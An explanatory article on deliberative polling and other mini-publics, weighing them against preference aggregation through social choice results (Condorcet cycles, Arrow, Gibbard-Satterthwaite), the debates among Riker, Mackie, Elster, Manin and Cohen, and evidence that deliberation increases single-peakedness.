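# Deliberative polling and mini-publics as alternatives to preference aggregation

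## What preference aggregation and mini-publics are

A mini-public is a small group of people, selected largely by lot to resemble a population, who study a public question, discuss it together and then report their views. Governments, universities and some companies have convened them. In most public consultation, pollsters or election officials instead collect the preferences people already have and add them up. Political theorists call this aggregation, and many have proposed deliberation in mini-publics as an alternative.

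In a project named America in One Room, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the organisation Helena asked 175 registered voters in Pennsylvania whether college tuition should be free, much as an ordinary pollster would, and 59% were in favour. The voters then met in Philadelphia, where they talked in small groups and questioned experts and politicians from both parties. When they were polled again, support for free tuition had fallen to 47%, and support for more visas for low-skilled workers had risen from 25% to 50%, according to *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides*, Stanford CDDRL's announcement of the results.

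A random sample of 175 has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so 47% does not establish that most Pennsylvanians would withhold support after the same experience. The announcement also gives no results for a control group (comparable people who answer both questionnaires but do not attend), so it is unclear how much of the 12-point fall came from the discussion. Still, support was above 50% before the event and below 50% after it, so an official who wanted to know what the public thinks about free tuition would have had two answers to choose from.

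### Preferences, aggregation rules and deliberation

In voting theory, a preference is a ranking of options. Someone who prefers free tuition to cheaper student loans, and cheaper loans to no change, has a preference ordering over these three options.

An aggregation rule turns individual preferences into a collective choice. Christian List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, describes it as a function that takes a profile, which lists each person's vote or ranking, and returns a decision. Suppose three people vote on options x and y, and the profile is (x, x, y). Majority rule selects x, a rule that requires unanimity produces no decision, and a dictatorship of the third person selects y.

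There is a strong case for majority rule when voters choose between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that gives a result for every possible set of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and responds positively to votes, meaning that a switch towards the winning option never hurts it and a switch during a tie breaks the tie. But with three or more options, majority preferences can be circular (a Condorcet cycle), and Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for ranking the options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

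The aggregation function does not depend on why people hold their preferences. A vote cast after a month of reading and a vote cast on a hunch are identical entries in the profile if they express the same preference. Deliberative theorists object to this.

Deliberation is informed discussion of the options and the reasons for them that is substantive, balanced and civil. The political scientists Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, spell it out as five criteria:

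- Informed: speakers support their arguments with reasonably accurate factual claims.
- Balanced: arguments meet contrary arguments.
- Conscientious: participants are willing to talk and listen, with civility and respect.
- Substantive: participants weigh arguments on their merits, whoever makes them and however well.
- Comprehensive: every view that a significant part of the population holds gets attention.

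These criteria exclude much everyday conversation, but they are modest by the standards of the field. Some philosophers require participants to reason from principles that everyone could accept, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is associated with an ideal of discussion free of power altogether. Fishkin and Luskin require neither of these, nor agreement at the end, and they treat deliberation as a matter of degree. List also leaves agreement out of his definition, because if deliberation meant discussion that ends in consensus, there would be hardly any of it to study. He defines it as a procedure designed to promote good discussion, so organisers can follow the procedure and still get a poor conversation.

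### Three models of collective decision

List sets out three ways aggregation and deliberation could relate. In the pure aggregative model, a rule combines people's preferences into a decision. In the pure deliberative model, discussion replaces the rule and leads directly to a consensus or compromise. In the mixed model, people deliberate first and then vote.

The political theorist Jon Elster summarised the pure deliberative model in 1986: rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous, leaving nothing to aggregate. List thinks this is unrealistic. Very few organisations decide by consensus alone (the Quakers are the usual example), and participants in deliberative polls tend to learn things and change their minds without becoming unanimous.

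Practice supports his view, since most real mini-publics follow the mixed model. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Ieva Česnulaitytė's chapter in a 2020 report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares twelve designs. Members of citizens' assemblies, the longest and most elaborate of these, most commonly adopt their recommendations by majority vote, and often add a minority report for views that did not win a majority. Deliberative polls end by counting answers to a questionnaire. Only the consensus conference comes close to the pure deliberative model, because its members usually have to agree on their recommendations.

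Members of mini-publics can reach very high levels of agreement. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which three-quarters of proposed policies won the support of more than 90% of members. Members may well drop or soften unpopular proposals before the final vote, which would help explain this support. The vote still matters, because organisers often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75% of members back. This supermajority rule is itself a way of aggregating preferences.

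An "alternative to aggregation" usually still counts preferences, but changes which ones are counted. The rule may still be majority voting, applied to different preferences and to a few dozen or a few hundred voters instead of millions. Fishkin and Luskin argue that this need not violate political equality, by which they mean equal consideration of everyone's preferences through equal voting power. If a lottery picks the participants, each citizen has the same chance of being chosen.

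### Why ordinary polls may record weak opinions

Changing the input makes sense only if something is wrong with it. Two arguments from the 1950s and 1960s suggest that many of the opinions pollsters collect rest on little information or thought.

In *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs gave a reason why people would not bother to inform themselves. Acquiring a piece of information is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort, which is mainly time. Let B be what a citizen would gain if the better party wins, and p the probability that a single vote decides the election. Finding out which party is better is then worth at most p × B. If B is $10,000 and p is one in a million, that is one cent. Most people therefore do best to rely only on information that reaches them without effort, from the car radio or from friends. Political scientists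 call this rational ignorance.

Downs allowed that some people have reason to become informed because they enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. But for most citizens, he thought ignorance was "a highly rational response to the facts of political life in a large democracy". Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but no individual can bring one about by studying. Governments can force people to pay for national defence, but they cannot easily force them to be informed, because there is no agreement on how much a citizen should know or how to measure it.

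Downs was writing about elections, but a respondent to an opinion poll has even less reason to prepare, since the answer elects nobody. A mini-public makes preparing easier, because organisers supply the information and set aside the time, and gives members more reason to do it, because each is one voice in a room rather than one in millions. Fishkin and Luskin report that people who have agreed to attend a deliberative poll, and know it will probably be televised, start following the issue and talking about it weeks beforehand.

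Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) presented evidence that many survey answers reflect little real opinion. In the study he used, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin. Converse estimated from congressional voting records that the figure for members of Congress would be about 18 in 20.

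Converse used the pattern of answers over three interviews to rule out real changes of opinion as the main reason people's answers varied. If opinions evolve gradually, a person's second answer should predict the third better than the first does, but in general the two predicted it equally well. He concluded that the public divides into a core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answer more or less at random. If a share s of people hold stable views and the others flip a coin, the proportion on the same side in two interviews is s + (1 − s)/2, so a proportion of 13 in 20 implies that s is 30%.

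This two-group model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on that issue. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had genuinely changed their minds.

Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. James Fishkin recounts a later demonstration in McKinsey's *What the people think when they’re really thinking*. George Bishop, of the University of Cincinnati, polled people about the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and respondents readily gave their views on it.

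Converse anticipated the objection that unstable answers may come from vague questions. He found that people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question on that subject, so the wording was good enough for people who cared. Some survey researchers raise a stronger objection. They attribute the instability to respondents holding conflicting considerations and answering from whichever comes to mind. Fishkin and Luskin suggest that "minimal attitudes" is often a fairer description than "non-attitudes". Discussion therefore has to give people with conflicting views a chance to weigh them, as well as provide information to people who have no view.

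Either way, the aim is a considered opinion, the view a person holds after learning about a question and discussing it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* claims that such opinions represent the conclusions the whole public would reach if it had the same chance to learn and discuss. This is a prediction about people who did not attend, and it holds only if the participants resemble them and the briefing and discussion did not bias the result. Ordinary polls are still useful for forecasting next week's election, which requires knowing the opinions people have now, since a vote based on a weak opinion counts as much as one based on a strong opinion.

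### The main formats

Mini-publics have become fairly common. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports 733 cases in the organisation's database, from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. In Germany, organisers launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026) of a count by the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie. Four formats recur in the research.

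A **citizens' jury** is a panel of at most a few dozen people who hear evidence for several days and write joint recommendations. Ned Crosby devised it in the United States in 1971, while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics.

A **consensus conference** brings together a still smaller group, who draw up questions for a panel of experts and then write recommendations that the whole group can accept. The Danish Board of Technology developed it in 1987, and organisers have used it mainly for new technologies, health and the environment.

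A **citizens' assembly** is larger and meets over many weekends, often to discuss constitutional questions, before its members vote on detailed recommendations. British Columbia, Canada, held the first in 2004, on electoral reform.

In a **deliberative poll**, which Fishkin devised in 1988, organisers privately survey a sample of people before and after a weekend of discussion. They do not ask the participants to reach agreement.

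The averages below come from Česnulaitytė and cover only processes that public authorities commissioned, up to early 2020.

| Format | People per panel | Days of meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | Joint recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Survey opinions and how they changed |

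The row for assemblies is based on six cases. Česnulaitytė classed several British processes called citizens' assemblies as juries because they were so short, so readers can't rely on the name to tell them how long the members met.

### Reasons and percentages

Mini-publics are qualitative in that they bring out reasons, trade-offs and conditions. In 2016, 48 residents of the German city of Wuppertal spent four days considering whether to build a cable car. They used a format called the planning cell, which is related to the citizens' jury and has small groups talk without a facilitator. An ordinary poll would have reported only the percentages for and against. The residents listed the arguments on both sides and advised the local government to work out the costs, benefits and funding options before it decided.

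The main purpose of a mini-public can be to set conditions. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", in which a mini-public would decide on behalf of internet users whether companies may use their data, for instance to train AI models, and on what terms. Individual users can seldom bargain over the terms in a consent notice.

The results of a deliberative poll are percentages on fixed questions, from a sample large enough for statistical tests. In a consensus conference of 16, by contrast, one person's change of mind moves the total by about six points. Participants in a deliberative poll give reasons in the small groups and in their questions to experts, but these reasons do not appear in the percentages. Stanford CDDRL attributed the fall in support for free tuition, from 59% to 47%, to participants weighing "budget realities". That may be right, but the percentages would look the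 same if participants had come to think free tuition unfair to people who never go to college. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by asking about reasons in the questionnaire or by studying what people said in the groups.

Česnulaitytė calls the design rigid because participants cannot change the process, and considers it better suited to tracking opinion than to producing detailed recommendations. The rigidity also makes it possible to measure changes in opinion. When members of an assembly spend months rewriting a proposal, they vote on a text that did not exist when they started, so there is no earlier answer to compare with their vote.

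## Why theorists turned from aggregation to deliberation

Weak opinions are a problem with what goes into a vote. By the early 1980s, many political scientists also worried about how votes are counted, which can go wrong even when every voter is well informed. Other theorists thought that even a flawless count could be a poor way to make political decisions, because it ignores where people's preferences come from.

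### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose nine people are choosing between free college tuition (x), cheaper student loans (y) and no change (z), and rank them like this:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x | y | z |
| 3 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

The people in the bottom row would rather leave the system alone, but if the government is going to spend money, they think it should abolish fees rather than run a loan scheme.

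Six of the nine prefer x to y, because the people who put z first side with those who put x first. Six also prefer y to z, and six prefer z to x. Whichever option the group adopts, two-thirds of its members would have preferred one particular alternative. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described in 1785.

If a committee in this position votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. If the chair starts with x against y, x wins and then loses to z. If the chair starts with y against z, y wins and then loses to x. The chair therefore decides the outcome by choosing the order, although each vote is fair.

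The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule would avoid the problem. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, gives a formal statement of the five conditions Arrow thought a rule should meet. In plain words:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete collective ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
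- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on where they place z.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two voters and three options. Majority voting on pairs of options fails only the condition that rules out cycles. A rule fails a condition if it violates it for even one possible set of rankings, so the theorem does not establish how often violations occur in practice.

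Most familiar voting systems violate the fourth condition, usually called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count, in which voters award points by rank, is one such system. In List's example, fifteen voters rank four options, giving four points to their first choice, three to their second, and so on.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | x, z, w, y |
| 8 | z, x, y, w |
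| 1 | y, x, z, w |

Option z wins with 52 points, and x comes second with 51. Suppose the single voter in the bottom row instead submits the ranking x, y, w, z. Then x wins with 52 points to z's 51. The collective ranking of x and z has reversed, even though no voter has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

The lone voter has also gained by lying, since this voter truly prefers x to z. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this weakness is general. Suppose a rule accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner, and can select any of at least three options depending on the votes. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. Elster (1986) notes in *The Market and the Forum* that nobody would have a reason to lie if officials drew one ballot at random and followed it, but few people would want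 to run a country that way.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The lone voter needed to know how the other fourteen would vote, and voters in a large election rarely have that information. Some strategic voting also looks harmless. In the 2000 US presidential election, some Ralph Nader supporters voted for Al Gore because Nader had little chance of winning and they preferred Gore to George W. Bush.

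### Riker's attack on the popular will

The political scientist William Riker used these results in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) to argue against populism, by which he meant the belief that elections reveal what the people want. Mackie (2009) sets out Riker's reasoning in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*. Majorities can cycle, so whoever controls the agenda may control the result. Voters can misrepresent their preferences, and different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. It is therefore impossible to tell from the result alone what voters wanted, and there may have been no coherent popular will to find. Riker still valued elections because they let citizens remove officials.

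Two reasonable voting rules can select different winners from the same electorate, even when there are no cycles and everyone votes honestly. In an example of Mackie's, 51% of voters rank three options A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 14% rank them C, B, A. Majority voting on pairs selects A, which 49% of voters consider the worst option. The Borda count selects B, which everyone ranks first or second.

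Riker's view was once close to orthodoxy in American political science, but it has lost support. Mackie, who had argued against it at length in a 2003 book, holds that cycles among ordinary voters are either absent or trivial. Three voters can rank three options in 216 possible combinations, only 12 of which produce a cycle. Theorists used to estimate the risk in larger groups by assuming that every ranking is equally likely, which makes cycles more common as voters and options are added. But real people live in the same world, and their preferences are correlated. Mackie claims that the slightest departure from the assumption makes cycles less likely as the electorate grows.

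That is too strong, because an electorate split evenly between the three rankings in the tuition example also departs from the assumption, and it would produce a cycle at any size. List says more cautiously that certain small departures can greatly reduce the risk. So the argument has to rest on evidence about actual preferences. Mackie cites studies of real citizens' rankings, which consistently found few or no cycles and found that the usual voting rules tended to agree on the winner. Mackie also re-examined the US Congress's votes on the Wilmot Proviso and the Powell amendment, which other scholars had presented as cycles, and found no cycle in either.

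An important exception arises when people are only dividing a sum of money. Some majority would always support taking money from one person and sharing it among the rest, so no division is stable. According to Mackie, some legislatures still settle such disputes by giving everyone a share, possibly out of concern for fairness.

The economist Amartya Sen answered Arrow in a different way, by questioning the restriction to rankings. A ranking doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one option to another, or how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Suppose the nine people in the tuition example score each option out of ten:

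| Voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 who put x first | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 who put y first | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 who put z first | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total from all nine | 45 | 69 | 45 |

List explains that once welfare can be compared between people, several rules meet Arrow's conditions, including adding up everyone's welfare and choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person.

Using scores instead of rankings gets around Arrow's theorem, but it requires assuming that nine points from one person mean the same as nine from another. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. They are easier to defend when a planner is judging people's welfare than when voters fill in the scores themselves, because voters can exaggerate. The three people who put z first prefer x to y, so they could make x win by 60 to 57 by giving x ten points and y none.

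Mackie thinks Riker's influence helps explain why theorists became so interested in discussion. They believed in democracy, but political scientists had taught them that voting was meaningless, so they looked for democracy's value elsewhere. If cycles are as rare as Mackie says, this was a poor reason to turn away from voting. But many of these theorists also objected to aggregation on moral grounds, and that objection doesn't depend on whether majorities cycle.

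### Preferences taken as given

Elster didn't regard the impossibility theorems as decisive, and expected most of them to lose their force if preferences could be measured more richly. His deeper objection was that social choice theorists start from the preferences people happen to have. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. A planner could then give the grapes to someone else without frustrating any of the fox's preferences. But the fox dislikes the grapes only because it expected never to get them, so its dislike is a bad reason to deny it the grapes.

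Elster called these adaptive preferences. A school leaver who has concluded that college is not for people like her might tell a pollster that free tuition is a waste of money, and the pollster would count her as opposed. Preferences can also come from conformity, habit or a craving for novelty. All of these preferences are objectionable because of how they arose, whereas spiteful and sadistic ones are objectionable for their content, even if the person formed them independently.

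A shopper's choice mostly affects the shopper, so other people have little standing to criticise the reasons for it. But a voter helps decide what happens to everyone, and others may fairly object to being governed by someone's spite or resignation. Elster draws this contrast in "The Market and the Forum", where he argues that social choice theorists treat the forum, where citizens settle public questions, as if it were a market.

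An obvious reply is that somebody would have to decide which preferences are defective, and would abuse that power. Elster took this danger seriously, but he thought people could revise their own preferences through public discussion instead of having them censored.

The idea came from Jürgen Habermas, who held that politics aims at rational agreement and that the force of the better argument is the only legitimate pressure in a discussion. Elster presented what he called a "somewhat stylized" version of Habermas's theory. First, speakers in a public debate cannot argue for a policy just because it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good. Second, people who keep appealing to the common good will eventually come to care about it. Discussion could then protect interests that a vote leaves out. Elster observed that voters will stop their neighbours from dumping garbage in their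 backyards, but people not yet born cannot vote against garbage left for the future.

Elster himself raised doubts about both steps. On the first, people can usually find a public-spirited argument for whatever suits them. Several policies may serve the common good while each gives a different group an extra benefit, and each group will be drawn to the economic theory on which only its preferred policy works. Elster's example was the economic thinking of the early Reagan administration. On the second, people may bring their beliefs into line with their speeches merely to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency, and a preference formed that way is no more autonomous than the fox's.

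### Manin and Cohen on legitimacy

Elster thought discussion might improve preferences. The French political theorist Bernard Manin went further in an essay published in English in 1987. He rejected the assumption that citizens come to politics with their wills already formed, and argued that a decision's legitimacy comes from the process of forming the individual's will, "that is, deliberation itself" (quoted in Saward 2000, *Less than meets the eye*).

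In *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, a review of Manin's collected essays, Niesen (2025) explains that Manin saw deliberation as giving individuals the material to convince themselves. Manin did not expect them to end up agreeing, and he did not think deliberation had to be a conversation. He admired the assemblies of ancient Athens, where orators attacked each other's proposals and the listeners, who could be loud in their approval or rejection, made up their own minds. He thought that if nobody opposed a popular proposal, someone should be appointed to attack it.

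This leaves the question of why a majority should get its way at the end. In 1987 Manin answered that the larger number of supporters reflects the greater strength of the arguments on that side. This holds only if people vote on the arguments, and a count doesn't show whether a voter was persuaded by a good case or was protecting an interest. Manin later gave up the general claim. In the last version Niesen describes, whether a deliberation should end in a majority vote depends on its purpose. The later essays put more weight on respect, since a majority that has to give the minority reasons is at least treating it as worth persuading.

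The American philosopher Joshua Cohen tried to say exactly what an ideal discussion would be. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Cohen made the legitimacy of an outcome depend on whether equals could reach "free and reasoned agreement" on it. The ideal procedure has four features:

- It is free: no prior authority binds the participants except the conditions of deliberation itself, and they can act on what they decide.
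- It is reasoned: participants must give reasons for and against proposals, and expect those reasons, not their power, to settle the matter.
- The participants are equal, both under the rules and in the sense that existing wealth and power do not determine their chance to contribute.
- It aims at a consensus based on reasons that everyone finds persuasive.

Cohen didn't think fairness alone could justify public deliberation about the common good. Interest groups with equal bargaining power could strike fair deals without mentioning the common good. He saw public reasoning between equals as an ideal in its own right, one that institutions should copy as far as they can.

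### Would discussion make voting unnecessary?

The pure deliberative model rests on the boldest claim in this literature, that rational discussion would end in unanimity. Elster described this claim as part of a stylised version of Habermas's view and went on to reject it, though people often quote it from his essay. Discussions have time limits, which are often tighter for more important issues, and a group that hasn't agreed when time runs out has to vote. Elster concluded that changing preferences can supplement aggregation but never replace it.

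More time for discussion might not produce agreement. Elster thought people might hold ultimate values that no argument could reconcile, and Cohen conceded that even ideal conditions don't guarantee that people will find reasons persuasive to everyone. If they don't, Cohen has them vote by some form of majority rule. In Cohen's view, this vote should still differ from an ordinary one because the voters have been looking for reasons that others could accept.

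Talking can also uncover disagreement. Mackie imagines people who all want to end a failed war. One is a pacifist, another wants to free the army for a new conquest, and a third sympathises with the enemy. They agree on the policy until they hear each other's reasons, and afterwards they may find it harder to work together on anything.

Elster would have more confidence in a decision with some votes against it than in a unanimous one, since people may shift their real preferences towards whatever the majority seems to want. A secret ballot doesn't solve this, because by then the voters who have shifted sincerely hold the majority's view. These errors also don't cancel out, as independent mistakes sometimes do. The near-unanimous votes in some citizens' assemblies could reflect good arguments or this kind of conformity, and the totals alone don't show which.

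Requiring consensus doesn't get rid of aggregation either. Unanimity is a voting rule that gives each member a veto, so anyone who prefers the status quo can preserve it by refusing to agree. Few theorists today claim that deliberation can replace aggregation. Peter (2016), in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*, contrasts earlier accounts, including Habermas's, which aimed at consensus, with contemporary ones that accept lasting dissent and leave room for voting.

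Some critics object to consensus even as an ideal. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe is the best known of several who, in the summary by Scudder (2015), argue that the pursuit of agreement crowds out difference and leaves some people ignored. On this view conflict is a permanent part of politics, and a group that announces a consensus has probably stopped listening to someone. (Critics also argue that discussion favours confident and educated speakers, which would be a problem whether or not the group sought agreement.)

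Mouffe's objection is strong against a consensus conference, where a lone dissenter holds up the whole report and will feel pressure to give way. It is much weaker against a deliberative poll, whose organisers never ask for agreement, or against Manin, who wanted more open opposition. Niesen notes that Manin, in his historical work, traced part of the French Revolution's slide into terror to the Jacobins' habit of treating dissenters as enemies of the nation.

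### Legitimacy and the fair count

Saward makes the opposite objection, that deliberative theorists have undervalued voting. He asks whether a decision could be democratically legitimate without a fair popular vote open to every adult. Theorists who answer no concede that deliberation is not the source of legitimacy, while those who answer yes must explain why their theory is still democratic.

Cohen's test makes the difficulty worse because it depends on what free and equal people *could* agree to, which somebody has to judge. A vote at least records what people chose. Real discussions also fall short of the ideal by varying amounts, and Saward sees no agreed way to determine how much legitimacy is lost when, for instance, too few people take part or they have too little time. People can also deliberate alone, by reading and thinking before they vote.

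Saward's question is a good objection to the view that deliberation is sufficient for legitimacy, but not to the more modest view that a legitimate decision needs both a fair vote and a public exchange of reasons. Mackie holds a view of this kind. A vote doesn't explain why one option is better than another, and people who will be bound by a decision are owed reasons for it. But a discussion among people who still disagree can't end fairly without a vote. A mini-public may meet both requirements for its own members, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont has objected that the millions of people outside it have neither deliberated nor voted.

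Theorists who accept that a vote must follow the discussion still need an answer to Arrow and Riker. The British political theorist David Miller (1992) offers one in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*. He describes deliberation as open discussion leading to an agreed judgement on policy, and argues that it is less vulnerable than simple aggregation to arbitrary rules and strategic voting. One reason is that people who have talked first may be able to choose a voting rule that suits the issue. In Mackie's example of A and B, they could discuss whether the majority should decide or whether the issue called for a compromise everybody could live with.

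Miller also thought that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked, which would rule out cycles. According to List, the political theorist David van Mill worried that free and open discussion could leave people with preferences that still cycle, while discussion controlled tightly enough to prevent this would sacrifice the freedom and equality that made it worth having. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, sided with Miller, arguing that deliberation can promote the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. Their argument depends on how discussion affects people's rankings, which logic alone can't settle.

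## Whether deliberation makes preferences easier to aggregate

Miller, Dryzek and List expected discussion to give people's rankings a common pattern, not to make people agree. This pattern could prevent cycles even among people who want different things.

### Single-peaked preferences

The three tuition options fall on a line according to how much the government would spend: free tuition (x), cheaper loans (y) and no change (z). A person's preferences are single-peaked on this line if they like options less the further those options lie from their favourite on either side. Someone whose favourite is free tuition must prefer cheaper loans to no change, while someone whose favourite is cheaper loans can rank the other two either way. With three options, a person's preferences are single-peaked as long as they don't rank the middle option last.

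A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that every member likes options less the further they are from their favorite in either direction. In the tuition example, ordering the options by spending meets this condition for six of the nine voters. The other three want no change but prefer free tuition to a loan scheme, so they rank the middle option last.

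The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting on pairs of options never produces a cycle when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. If the voters are lined up by their favourite options, the median voter has as many people to the left as to the right. The median voter and everyone to the left form a majority, and they all prefer the median voter's favourite to any option further right, because that option lies beyond it on the line. The same reasoning covers options further left, so the median voter's favourite beats every other option. An option that no other option can beat in a pairwise majority vote is called a Condorcet winner.

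Black's result avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up the condition that a rule must accept every combination of rankings. List explains that majority rule meets the other four conditions when all preferences are single-peaked. Voters also cannot gain by lying in that case, because a voter to the left of the median can change the result only by pretending to be to the right of it, which moves the result further from what that voter wants.

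The winning option may still be the first choice of very few people. If four people want free tuition, four want no change and one wants cheaper loans, and all have single-peaked preferences, cheaper loans beat each of the other options by 5 to 4. A group can therefore be deeply polarised and still have single-peaked preferences.

### Agreeing on what the choice is about

List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, separated agreement on what to choose from agreement on which dimension a choice is about, now usually called meta-agreement. People may disagree about whether to allow an industrial development, for example, but agree that the question is how to weigh jobs against the environment. List suggested that discussion could lead to single-peaked preferences in three steps, which List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful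 Democracy*, illustrated with a choice between energy sources:

1. People settle on a common dimension. They realise that some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, and come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment.
2. They place the options on it. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind power is cleaner and more expensive still.
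3. Each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, then gas, then coal.

List thought the first step was the hardest, because people have to agree on what matters. The second is often a question of fact, and the third is a question of consistency. Riker, though sceptical about voting, accepted that a shared dimension would prevent cycles, but he expected discussion to produce such a dimension only on "issues of minor importance".

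Preferences can also become single-peaked without meta-agreement. People may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings fit a single line, their followers' rankings will too. List and colleagues call this cue-taking, and note that it requires less learning and thought.

### Measuring how close a group comes

In a large group, at least a few people will probably have rankings that don't fit. Researchers therefore measure how close a group comes, using

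S = m/n

where n is the size of the group and m is the size of the largest subgroup whose preferences are all single-peaked on one ordering of the options. S is 1 if everyone fits.

S, the largest share of a group whose rankings are single-peaked on the same ordering of the options, has a minimum of 2^(k−1)/k! when people rank k options without ties. Of the k! possible rankings, 2^(k−1) are single-peaked on any given ordering. An ordering therefore fits that fraction of the group on average, and the best ordering fits at least that fraction. The minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five, so an S of 0.7 is barely above the minimum for three options but far above it for five.

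The nine tuition voters start at the minimum of 2/3. Suppose some of the three who rank the options z, x, y decide that a loan scheme would be better than free tuition after all, and switch to z, y, x:

| Voters who switch | S | x against y | y against z | z against x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/9 | 6–3 | 6–3 | 6–3 | Cycle |
| 1 | 7/9 | 5–4 | 6–3 | 6–3 | Cycle |
| 2 | 8/9 | 4–5 | 6–3 | 6–3 | y beats both rivals |

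The cycle ends if two people switch their second and third choices, even though everyone's first choice stays the same and the group is still split three ways.

Majorities can still cycle when S is 8/9, leaving no winner. This happens if four people rank the options x, y, z, four rank them y, z, x and one ranks them z, x, y. A higher S only makes cycles less likely, which List and colleagues confirmed by generating a million random sets of rankings of three options. List's *Two Concepts of Agreement* cites earlier studies which found that majorities are likely to be consistent even if only 75% of people, or somewhat fewer, fit the same ordering.

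### Evidence from nine deliberative polls

List and colleagues were the first to test the hypothesis empirically, using nine deliberative polls in which participants ranked at least three options before and after the event. Six were for Texas electric utilities. Participants in all six ranked policies such as conservation, new fossil fuel plants and new wind or solar plants, and in three they also ranked broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The other three polls covered whether Australia should become a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut. This gave thirteen rankings to compare.

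The researchers also judged each issue's salience, meaning how much public attention it had already received.

| Issue | Salience | Options | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, SWEPCO | Low | 4 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Electricity policies, CPL | Low | 4 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Electricity policies, WTU | Low | 4 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Electricity policies, Entergy | Low | 4 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
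| Electricity policies, HL&P | Low | 4 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Electricity policies, SPS | Low | 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | Low | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Electricity goals, SWEPCO | Moderate | 5 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Electricity goals, CPL | Moderate | 4 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Electricity goals, WTU | Moderate | 5 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Airport service, New Haven | High | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Head of state, Australia | High | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
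| Monarchy, Britain | High | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

S rose by 0.10 on average. The mean rise was 0.14 on low-salience issues and 0.12 on moderately salient ones, and S did not change overall on the three high-salience issues. Nine of the thirteen changes were statistically significant, but the test was rough because S has no known sampling distribution.

S rose most on the question of whether the towns around New Haven should share their property-tax revenue. The options already had a natural order, from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. S also rose on most of the electricity questions, where the options had no obvious order.

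List and colleagues expected little change on high-salience issues because people would already have discussed them. But S still had plenty of room to rise. Adjusted for the different minimums, so that 0 is the minimum and 1 is a perfect fit, S started at 0.27 on high-salience issues and 0.23 on low-salience ones. Entrenched opinions may be a better explanation than earlier discussion, but it is hard to tell from only three high-salience issues, all with three options.

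Participants did not generally come to agree on what to choose. List and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that two randomly drawn first choices match, calculated by adding up the squares of each option's share. This figure rose in only four of the thirteen cases and fell slightly on average. In the SWEPCO poll, 69% of participants with a first choice initially favoured wind or solar power. Afterwards, 51% favoured conservation and 29% wind or solar, so first choices were more divided, yet S had risen from 0.41 to 0.56.

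In ten of the thirteen cases, the researchers could divide participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose by an average of 0.15 among the better informed and 0.05 among the rest, and the rise was larger among the better informed in all ten cases. On high-salience issues, S rose by 0.08 among the better informed and fell by 0.11 among the rest.

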